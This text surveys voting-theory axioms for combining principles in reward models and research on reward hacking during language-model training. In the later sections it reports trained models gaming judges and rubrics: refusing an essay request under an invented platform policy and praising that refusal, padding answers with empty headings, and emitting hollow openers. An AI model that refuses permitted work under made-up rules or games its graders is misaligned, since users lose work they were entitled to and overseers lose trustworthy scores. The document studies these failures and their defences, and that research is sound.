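Gollapudi and Sharma took the same approach to search in *An Axiomatic Approach for Result Diversification* (2009). For an ambiguous query such as "eclipse", a search engine can show the best pages for the most likely meaning or cover several meanings. They treated this as choosing the set of k documents with the highest score, which depends on each document's relevance and the distance between each pair.

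| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all relevance values and distances by the same positive number leaves the best set unchanged. |
| Consistency | Making the chosen documents more relevant and more different from one another, and the rest less so, leaves the best set unchanged. |
| Richness | Any set can be the best one, given suitable relevance values and distances. |
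| Stability | The best set of k + 1 documents contains the best set of k. |
| Independence | A set's score doesn't depend on the relevance of documents outside it or on the distances between them. |
| Monotonicity | Adding a document never lowers a set's score. |
| Strength of relevance | The score can't ignore relevance. |
| Strength of similarity | The score can't ignore how similar the documents are. |

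According to their theorem, no function satisfies all eight. They then analysed several scoring functions to see which axioms each gives up. The simplest, max-sum, is

(k − 1) × (sum of relevance) + 2λ × (sum of distances)

where λ sets how much diversity counts. By their analysis it fails only stability.

An example with five equally relevant pages shows the failure. Suppose A and B are 10 apart, C, D and E are 9 apart from each other, and every other distance is 5. The best pair is A and B. The best three are C, D and E, whose distances add up to 27, while A and B with any third page reach only 20. A user who asks for one more result therefore loses both of the original two. BM25 avoids this because it scores each document separately, so its top three always include its top two. Scoring documents separately also prevents it from taking the similarity between them into account.

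The printed proof of the general theorem has a gap. It starts from inputs with a unique best set at each size, takes a document outside those sets, and doubles its distance from the chosen documents. Gollapudi and Sharma conclude from consistency that the best sets don't change, but their definition of consistency covers only changes that shrink an outside document's distances. If it also covered increases, max-sum would violate it, because an outside document that became different enough would enter the best set. Stability and max-sum do conflict, but the proof doesn't establish that all eight axioms are incompatible.

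The function was still useful without stability. For the query "cd player", a commercial product search engine's top ten contained seven Sony products and four brands. After reordering with max-sum, the top ten contained four Sony products and seven brands.

### Constraints that vote

Even compatible constraints require trade-offs on real documents, where their conditions hold only roughly. *Axiomatic Result Re-Ranking* (Hagen, Völske and colleagues, 2016) settles these trade-offs by voting. For each pair of documents among a search engine's top results, each constraint counts as a vote for one document or the other, or as an abstention. The method weights the votes, adds them up, and merges the totals into a new ranking with techniques from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision.

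The original ranking can also count as a vote. Suppose it has a weight of 0.43 and three constraints have 0.19 each. Any two constraints total only 0.38, so it takes all three, with a total of 0.57, to overturn the original order.

Merging is harder than adding because the totals can be circular. *ir_axioms*, a software package for this kind of re-ranking, includes KwikSort, which picks one document, puts the documents that beat it above and the others below, and repeats this within each part. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, starting from A gives the order C, A, B, which ignores B's win over C. Starting from B gives A, B, C, which ignores C's win over A. Every possible order ignores at least one of the three results.

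Hagen and colleagues re-ranked the results of 17 ranking functions on queries from the TREC web competitions of 2009 to 2014. Almost all of the functions improved, many of them significantly, though the extended abstract doesn't give the size of the gains. According to Völske and colleagues, the experiment combined 23 constraints, and the functions with significant gains included BM25 and the Dirichlet prior method. Part of the improvement may have come from new information instead of better compromises, because the 23 included new constraints on word proximity, which BM25 doesn't use. *Axiomatic Re-Ranking for Argument Retrieval* (Heinrich, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) proposes further constraints for argument search.

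When constraints are combined by voting, none is guaranteed to hold. Even a constraint that BM25's formula guarantees can be outvoted on any pair of documents. Someone also has to choose the weights.

### Three principles and one score

We can treat the principles in a reward model as voters in the same way. Suppose a developer wants answers to be accurate, clear and brief, and a judge gives three answers these marks out of 10.

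| Principle | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Clarity | 3 | 9 | 6 | B, C, A |
| Brevity | 5 | 2 | 9 | C, A, B |

A ranks above B on accuracy and brevity, B ranks above C on accuracy and clarity, and C ranks above A on clarity and brevity. Each principle gives a consistent ranking on its own, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A score that respected every majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

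If the developer turns these votes into preference pairs, two-thirds of the labels favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the lowest loss when all three scores are equal. It then predicts 50% for every pair, so its scores retain no information from the principles about how these answers compare.

If the weights are instead 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for each of the others, A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A by 0.6 to 0.4. The majorities are still circular, but the reward model now ranks A first, B second and C third. When every pair has equally many comparisons and the scores can take any value, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their total share of wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Here the totals are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C.

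Here the model overrides the narrowest majority, C's win over A. A voting method called ranked pairs does this by design. In an example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), it breaks a similar cycle by dropping the majority with the smallest margin.

No voting method avoids such choices altogether. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

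- It accepts any set of rankings and always returns a complete order without circles.
- It follows every unanimous preference.
- It decides between two options only by how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

The theorem applies to rules that take only rankings as input. It doesn't apply to adding up scores, because a total reflects how much better one answer is, not just which is better. But the developer then has to decide how many points for clarity are worth one point for accuracy.

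### Overruling a unanimous vote

A circle of majorities at least excuses a reward model for disappointing someone. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a failure with no such excuse. They studied two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some order agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards follow that order.

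They assumed that each answer has a fixed list of features, that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that each voter's ranking comes from another such sum. Many reward models compute a weighted sum in their last layer, so fixing the features amounts to freezing the rest of the network. Under these assumptions, they proved that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both axioms. Their proof contains an incorrect number, but correcting it does not change the result.

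Four answers with two features each are enough to produce a violation. Suppose one principle has two-thirds of the weight and scores each answer as 0.5 × feature 1 + feature 2. The other principle has one-third of the weight and scores each answer as the negative of feature 1.

| Answer | Features | Main principle | Other principle | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.87 |
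| B | 1, 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Both principles rank D above C, but the reward with the lowest loss, about 0.33 × feature 1 + 0.21 × feature 2, ranks C above D. The principles disagree on the other five pairs, and those pairs determine the two weights because their features differ greatly. C and D are so alike that ranking them wrongly raises the loss on that pair only from 0.6931 to 0.6937. Ranking them correctly would require a larger weight on feature 2 than on feature 1, which would raise the loss on the disputed pairs by more than it lowered the loss on C and D.

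The example also shows that the proof is limited to reversals between almost identical answers. If D is ten times as far from C, at (−0.1, 0.1), training ranks the two correctly. The theorem doesn't show that a reward model will reverse a large unanimous preference. However, a language model in training can exploit even small errors if they all point the same way.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that a weighted sum can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority. This requires many separate calculations instead of a single loss, so it doesn't fit easily into how developers train reward models.

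### Do larger models escape?

Bradley–Terry training respects unanimous preferences if the reward model can give the training answers any set of scores and the data includes comparisons of every pair. The failure arises because a weighted sum of a few features can't produce every set of scores. A more flexible model might therefore seem to fix it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making a reward function more flexible does not by itself ensure that it respects unanimous preferences. They treat principles as the voters, because a handful of principles will often agree on a pair of answers, whereas a large group of people rarely does. They kept the features fixed and replaced the weighted sum with a polynomial. For any limit on the polynomial's degree, there is a set of answers on which the best-fitting reward reverses a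 unanimous preference. They proved the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, as long as the width is at least two and the network's constants stay within a suitable bound.

For each model there is a bad dataset, but the dataset has to grow with the model. Hollender and Kraiczy's construction for polynomials of degree d uses d × (d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It also depends on two nearly identical answers, like C and D above. A developer with a particular dataset can avoid this construction by using a bigger model.

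Today's reward models are transformers, usually with billions of parameters, and developers train the whole network, not just the last layer. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to transformers of any fixed design on top of fixed features, but they have not proved it. So the theorems don't show that current reward models contradict the principles they were built from. But size doesn't rule this out, because a model that fits every training pair can still reverse a unanimous preference between two new answers.

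Hollender and Kraiczy also looked for conditions on the data that would solve the problem. Each comparison has a direction (which features differ, and in what proportion) and a length (how much they differ). They proved that if at least two of the principles differ, and the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a weighted sum respects every unanimous preference, including those between answers that aren't in the data. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary.

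Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require new data. Rescaling alone can also make some rankings worse. In the example above, the difference between A and C is 158 times as long as the difference between D and C. Rescaling every comparison to the same length puts D above C, as both principles require, but it also puts B above A, which violates the principle with two-thirds of the weight.

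Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in that case. If two principles split the votes, the reward would have to follow the first completely when it has 51% of the votes and the second completely when the first has 49%, although a developer might prefer a compromise.

### The least correction that restores the axioms

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the weighted sum but let each answer's reward deviate from it by an amount they call slack. They look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. If three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can only rank them in that order or its reverse. With a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's reward puts it first, because the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2.

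The method makes no assumptions about where the voters' rankings come from. It requires each preferred answer to lead by at least a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, it drops enough of them to break every cycle but never drops a unanimous preference.

Slack exists only for answers in the training data, so a developer can't use it to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore built a second version that also penalizes the weighted sum for each preference it fails to respect by the required margin. The developer then discards the slack and keeps the weighted sum. The researchers tested both versions on 500 questions about public issues, each with four statements written by a language model and ranked by five people. The table shows how many preferences the weighted sum reversed once they removed the slack.

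| Method | All preferences | Unanimous | Other majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Bradley–Terry training reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so violations are uncommon but do occur with real answers. The other rows are less impressive than they look, because the researchers counted reversals on the same preferences they had used for fitting, and each weighted sum had 768 adjustable weights. The results therefore can't show whether the new methods rank unseen answers better, which is what a reward model is for. The comparison also favours a method that directly penalizes violations over one not designed to minimize them.

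The total slack is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the margin. With a margin of 0.00001, ranking all 2,000 statements without any features would take a total slack of at most 0.02. The smallest total found was about 0.002, so the features removed most of the need for slack, but the total looks small mainly because the margin is small.

### Settling clashes between written principles

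Developers of real reward models seldom use these rules. They settle conflicts with weights, priorities or a judge's discretion, or leave them to the training data. These methods give different results when applied to the accurate answer A, the clear answer B and the brief answer C.

| Method | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Draw one principle at random for each pair | Three equal scores, if the judge is equally confident under each principle |
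| Let the principle with the largest gap decide | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Add the marks with equal weights | C wins with 19, against 18 for B and 17 for A |
| Count accuracy twice | A wins with 26, against 25 for B and 23 for C |
| Count clarity twice | B wins with 27, against 25 for C and 20 for A |
| Put accuracy first | A wins |

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues drew principles at random, so the developer doesn't have to rank them. But this amounts to a vote with equal weights, so opposing principles can cancel out and leave the reward model indifferent. In *SALMON*, Sun and colleagues let the strongest preference decide. As the table shows, that rule can produce circular labels even when every principle gives a clear order of the answers, and a reward model that gives each answer one score can't fit all of those labels.

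Fixed weights never rank answers in a circle, because they give each answer a total score. But any answer can win with the right weights, and strength on one principle can make up for a serious failure on another, as in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubric. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights for OpenAI's rules to examples in a known order, so the choice of examples determines the weights.

A strict priority order also avoids circles and prevents such compensation. It makes the first principle a dictator in Arrow's sense, so the others matter only when the first is tied. If A led in accuracy by a tenth of a mark, A would still win however unclear it was, so errors in the judge's accuracy marks would decide many close cases. Yu and colleagues got good results by ranking correctness above length, but none of their test pairs was nearly tied on correctness.

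Treating small gaps as ties can bring the circles back. Suppose three answers score 9, 8 and 7 for accuracy and 3, 5 and 7 for clarity, and a one-mark gap in accuracy counts as a tie, which clarity then decides. The second answer beats the first on clarity, and the third beats the second the same way. But the first beats the third on accuracy, because that gap is two marks.

A judge with discretion can treat a dangerous error as decisive in one case and a trivial error as negligible in another. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, this kind of judging worked better than the weighted sum. If the judge rates each answer separately, the ratings can't be circular, though its choices between pairs can be. But the judge's trade-offs are not written down. To learn how it weighs clarity against accuracy, a developer has to vary one property of an answer at a time and watch the rating, and the trade-off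 may be different for the next question.

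## Gaming of reward models and rubrics during training, 2022 to 2026

Early in training, a language model's answers resemble those its reward model was trained on, so a higher score usually means a better answer. But the reward model overrates some answers, and training reinforces those along with the good ones. As training continues, the easy improvements run out and the answers become less like the reward model's training data, so its errors grow. The eventual result is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

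### A reference score that peaks and falls

Measuring overoptimization takes quality judgments on a huge number of answers, and human labels are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

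They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's with a quantity called KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. If d is its square root, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

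reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces it. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question, and returns to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

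Larger proxy reward models and more data reduced over-optimization. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, helped only as much as stopping training early would have. The size of the language model made little difference in a comparison of only two sizes. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under methods that train directly on preferences.

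Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it only exaggerates gains in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, an answer with a proxy score 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves might not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy.

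### Larger reward models and LLM judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grows roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their simplified theory, the gain can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

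where σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. When data is the limit, doubling this ceiling means raising M to about the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A plain logarithm fits some of the results about as well, but it also grows very slowly. More preference data is therefore an expensive defence.

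A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using LLM judges with up to 14 billion parameters. On a fixed test, judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately trained the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the model trained with the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the model trained with the other judge peaked at 961. The reference judge also answered immediately, which may have favoured judges that did the same.

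*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Judges without reasoning led to severe gaming at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it appeared later with larger judges. With reasoning judges, the score from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. How the judges were trained may explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues first taught their judges to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had, their reasoning judges failed too.

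The rising reference score was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from one of these models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found the same trick throughout. When asked for an essay on good habits, for example, the model refused, invented a platform policy that forbids writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

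### Criteria met in form only

Rubrics make gaming easier to study, because researchers can see which criteria a grader wrongly credits. For the main experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected.

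| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures probably understate the errors, since a criterion counted as met if at least one judge on the panel approved it. The panel is also only a stand-in for experts, though its judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

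The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer had implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted related content instead of what the criterion required, often just because the answer was on the right topic, much as a keyword-stuffed page can match a query without answering it. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

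On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

Even correct grading didn't guarantee better answers. A panel of three judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without them. After training, scores on a seven-point scale were 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

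The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding a fault or being verifiably correct. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger decline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

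It is hard to tell exactly when gaming begins in ordinary training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore plants known biases in a rubric judge, so that researchers can find the step at which a model starts to exploit them.

### Do stated principles help?

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared rubrics with a single overall rating from an LLM by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward.

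| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 42.2% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| Rubrics written by a language model | 39.5% | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |

Human-written rubrics beat the single rating on these and six other measures. Rubrics from a language model had a much smaller advantage and did worse than the single rating on unadjusted AlpacaEval, so part of the benefit came from what people put into the rubrics. The comparison covers only the finished models, so it doesn't show whether rubrics delayed gaming.

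In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why a rubric can be mostly right and still fail. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β), where a smaller β allows more change. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, answers in the top tenth by reward make up 63% of the trained model's output, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking the highest-scoring answers therefore matter far more than mistakes in ranking poor ones.

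Ordinary rubrics are weak at comparing strong answers because two such answers often meet the same criteria. With their initial rubrics, Zhang and colleagues identified the better of two stronger answers only 40% of the time, counting ties as errors. They then had GPT-4.1 compare excellent answers and add criteria that separated them, which raised accuracy to 48%. On medical questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. Over-optimization still occurred, but it began much later.

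Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary reward model 5,000 answers from sources other than the model being trained, but it did not improve as a training signal. This suggests that rubrics make better use of a few excellent examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others have trained good reward models on such answers with far more data.

However, a rubric alone doesn't stop gaming. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each question. Its agreement with the reference judge rose from 0.88 to 0.90 (1 is perfect), but the models trained with it still gamed it.

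### Caps on the reward

A yes-or-no criterion limits the reward for repetition even more strictly than BM25 usually does, because meeting it twice adds nothing to the score, as in BM25 with k1 = 0. A model can then raise its score by covering more criteria, as a keyword-stuffed page does by covering more words. But a rubric that mostly lists things to include has no equivalent of length normalization, which may be one reason the answers in these experiments grew so long.

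A cap on the total reward keeps the answers in the same order, so best-of-n still picks the same one. If developers pass the total through the sigmoid function σ, raising the total from 2 to 4 adds 0.10 to the reward, and raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 0.02, but a higher total still gets a higher reward. BM25's cap can change the order because it applies to each word's score before the formula adds the scores up.

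In GRPO, a cap on the total may do even less, because the method divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.98 and 0.998 have the same effect on training as scores of 0 and 1. Raychev and colleagues saw a similar cancellation when training their judges. Their bonus for consistent verdicts doubled every correct reward in a group, so the division removed it.

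*AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents that use tools, caps an answer's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no words with the retrieved text, however highly an LLM judge rates it. Retrieval researchers would find this cap familiar. The paper reports no measurement of its effect, and one shared word would apparently be enough to avoid it.

### Several judges and revised rubrics

Combining several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels improved performance by up to 15%, but this was on fixed tests, not in training. According to the title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The invented platform policies illustrate this limit. They emerged in training against a small Qwen judge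 but also fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a panel of all three would probably have approved them.

Developers can also revise the reward as the model changes. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version and add about eight new criteria per question. Some of these, such as one against listing too many details, targeted gaming. The AlpacaEval win rate was 55.0%, compared with 46.4% using fixed human-written rubrics. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 36.2% to 38.1%.

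For ordinary reward models, the equivalent is to collect new preference labels and retrain. The curve from Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization with diminishing gains.

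### Hiding criteria and stopping early

At each training step, Yang and colleagues dropped a random share of the rubric's criteria and scored all answers to a question on the rest. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | Science, best score | Science, average late in training | Medical, best score | Medical, average late in training |
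|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

On science questions, dropping half the criteria reduced the score's fall from its peak to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. On the medical questions, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Each setting had only one run.

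Near-duplicate criteria weaken this defence. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways and each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical average to 27.0%, possibly because the model was learning to game those criteria.

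Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropping criteria. The science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5%, while the models trained with dropped criteria finished near 53%. But the training grader's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop, and Yang and colleagues' reference judge costs 20 times as much to run.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that needs no outside judge. The researchers show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. If that probability is nearly as high as it was with the rubric, the model has learned what it can from the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

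### Penalties for known tricks

Developers can train a judge to reject a trick once they have seen it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model in training came to produce only empty openers such as "Thought process:", which a 72-billion-parameter judge rewarded even though the judge was given the correct solution for comparison. The researchers retrained smaller judges on examples of such openers, which made them much harder to fool this way.

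The defence works only for tricks that developers have noticed. Correcting one bias can also shift training pressure to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

### Publishers and models in training

Web publishers and models in training both exploit the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure, but they learn differently. Publishers usually see only rankings, often wait a long time for an edit to take effect, and copy higher-ranked competitors. A model in training gets a score for every answer, and those scores directly change how it writes the next ones.

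The number of texts is also very different. The students in Raifer and colleagues' ranking competition produced roughly 1,240 documents in eight rounds. One of Raychev and colleagues' training runs produced two answers to each of 192 questions per step, or about 177,000 answers in 460 steps.

Publishers also have other aims, which limit what they will do to a page. A shop that fills its page with repeated words may rank higher but lose customers. A model in training has no such reason to avoid an unreadable answer that the reward model scores highly. Training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Shortcuts can also spread much faster in training than in search. If many rubrics include "well organized", a model that learns to satisfy the grader with empty headings can immediately use them on every question those rubrics cover.

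In other ways, developers have the easier job. A search engine can't stop publishers from editing their pages, and its users see the results immediately. Developers can halt training, read the model's answers, return to an earlier version and change the reward before anyone uses the system.

### Evidence from outside the answer

Search engines could also use links and clicks, which are meant to come from people other than the page's author, though spammers learned to fake links. Most reward models take only the question and the answer as input, so the model being trained controls everything they score.

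The closest equivalent to outside evidence is a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds. A program can run code against tests or compare a number with the correct result. As Rezaei and colleagues note, this works only in limited domains, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Having a correct answer to compare against doesn't prevent gaming if an LLM does the comparing, as the reward for empty openers showed.

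Citations allow a similar check on factual answers, since a program can open the cited page and look for the quoted passage. The graders in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments received only the question, the answer and the rubric, so they could reward a citation without being able to confirm that the source existed.

Human audits can catch tricks that no automatic check was designed to find. The reference judge and the public benchmark both missed the invented platform policies, and people found them by reading about 100 answers. That sample was large enough because every one of those answers contained the trick. If a trick appeared in only 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 would miss it more than a third of the time.
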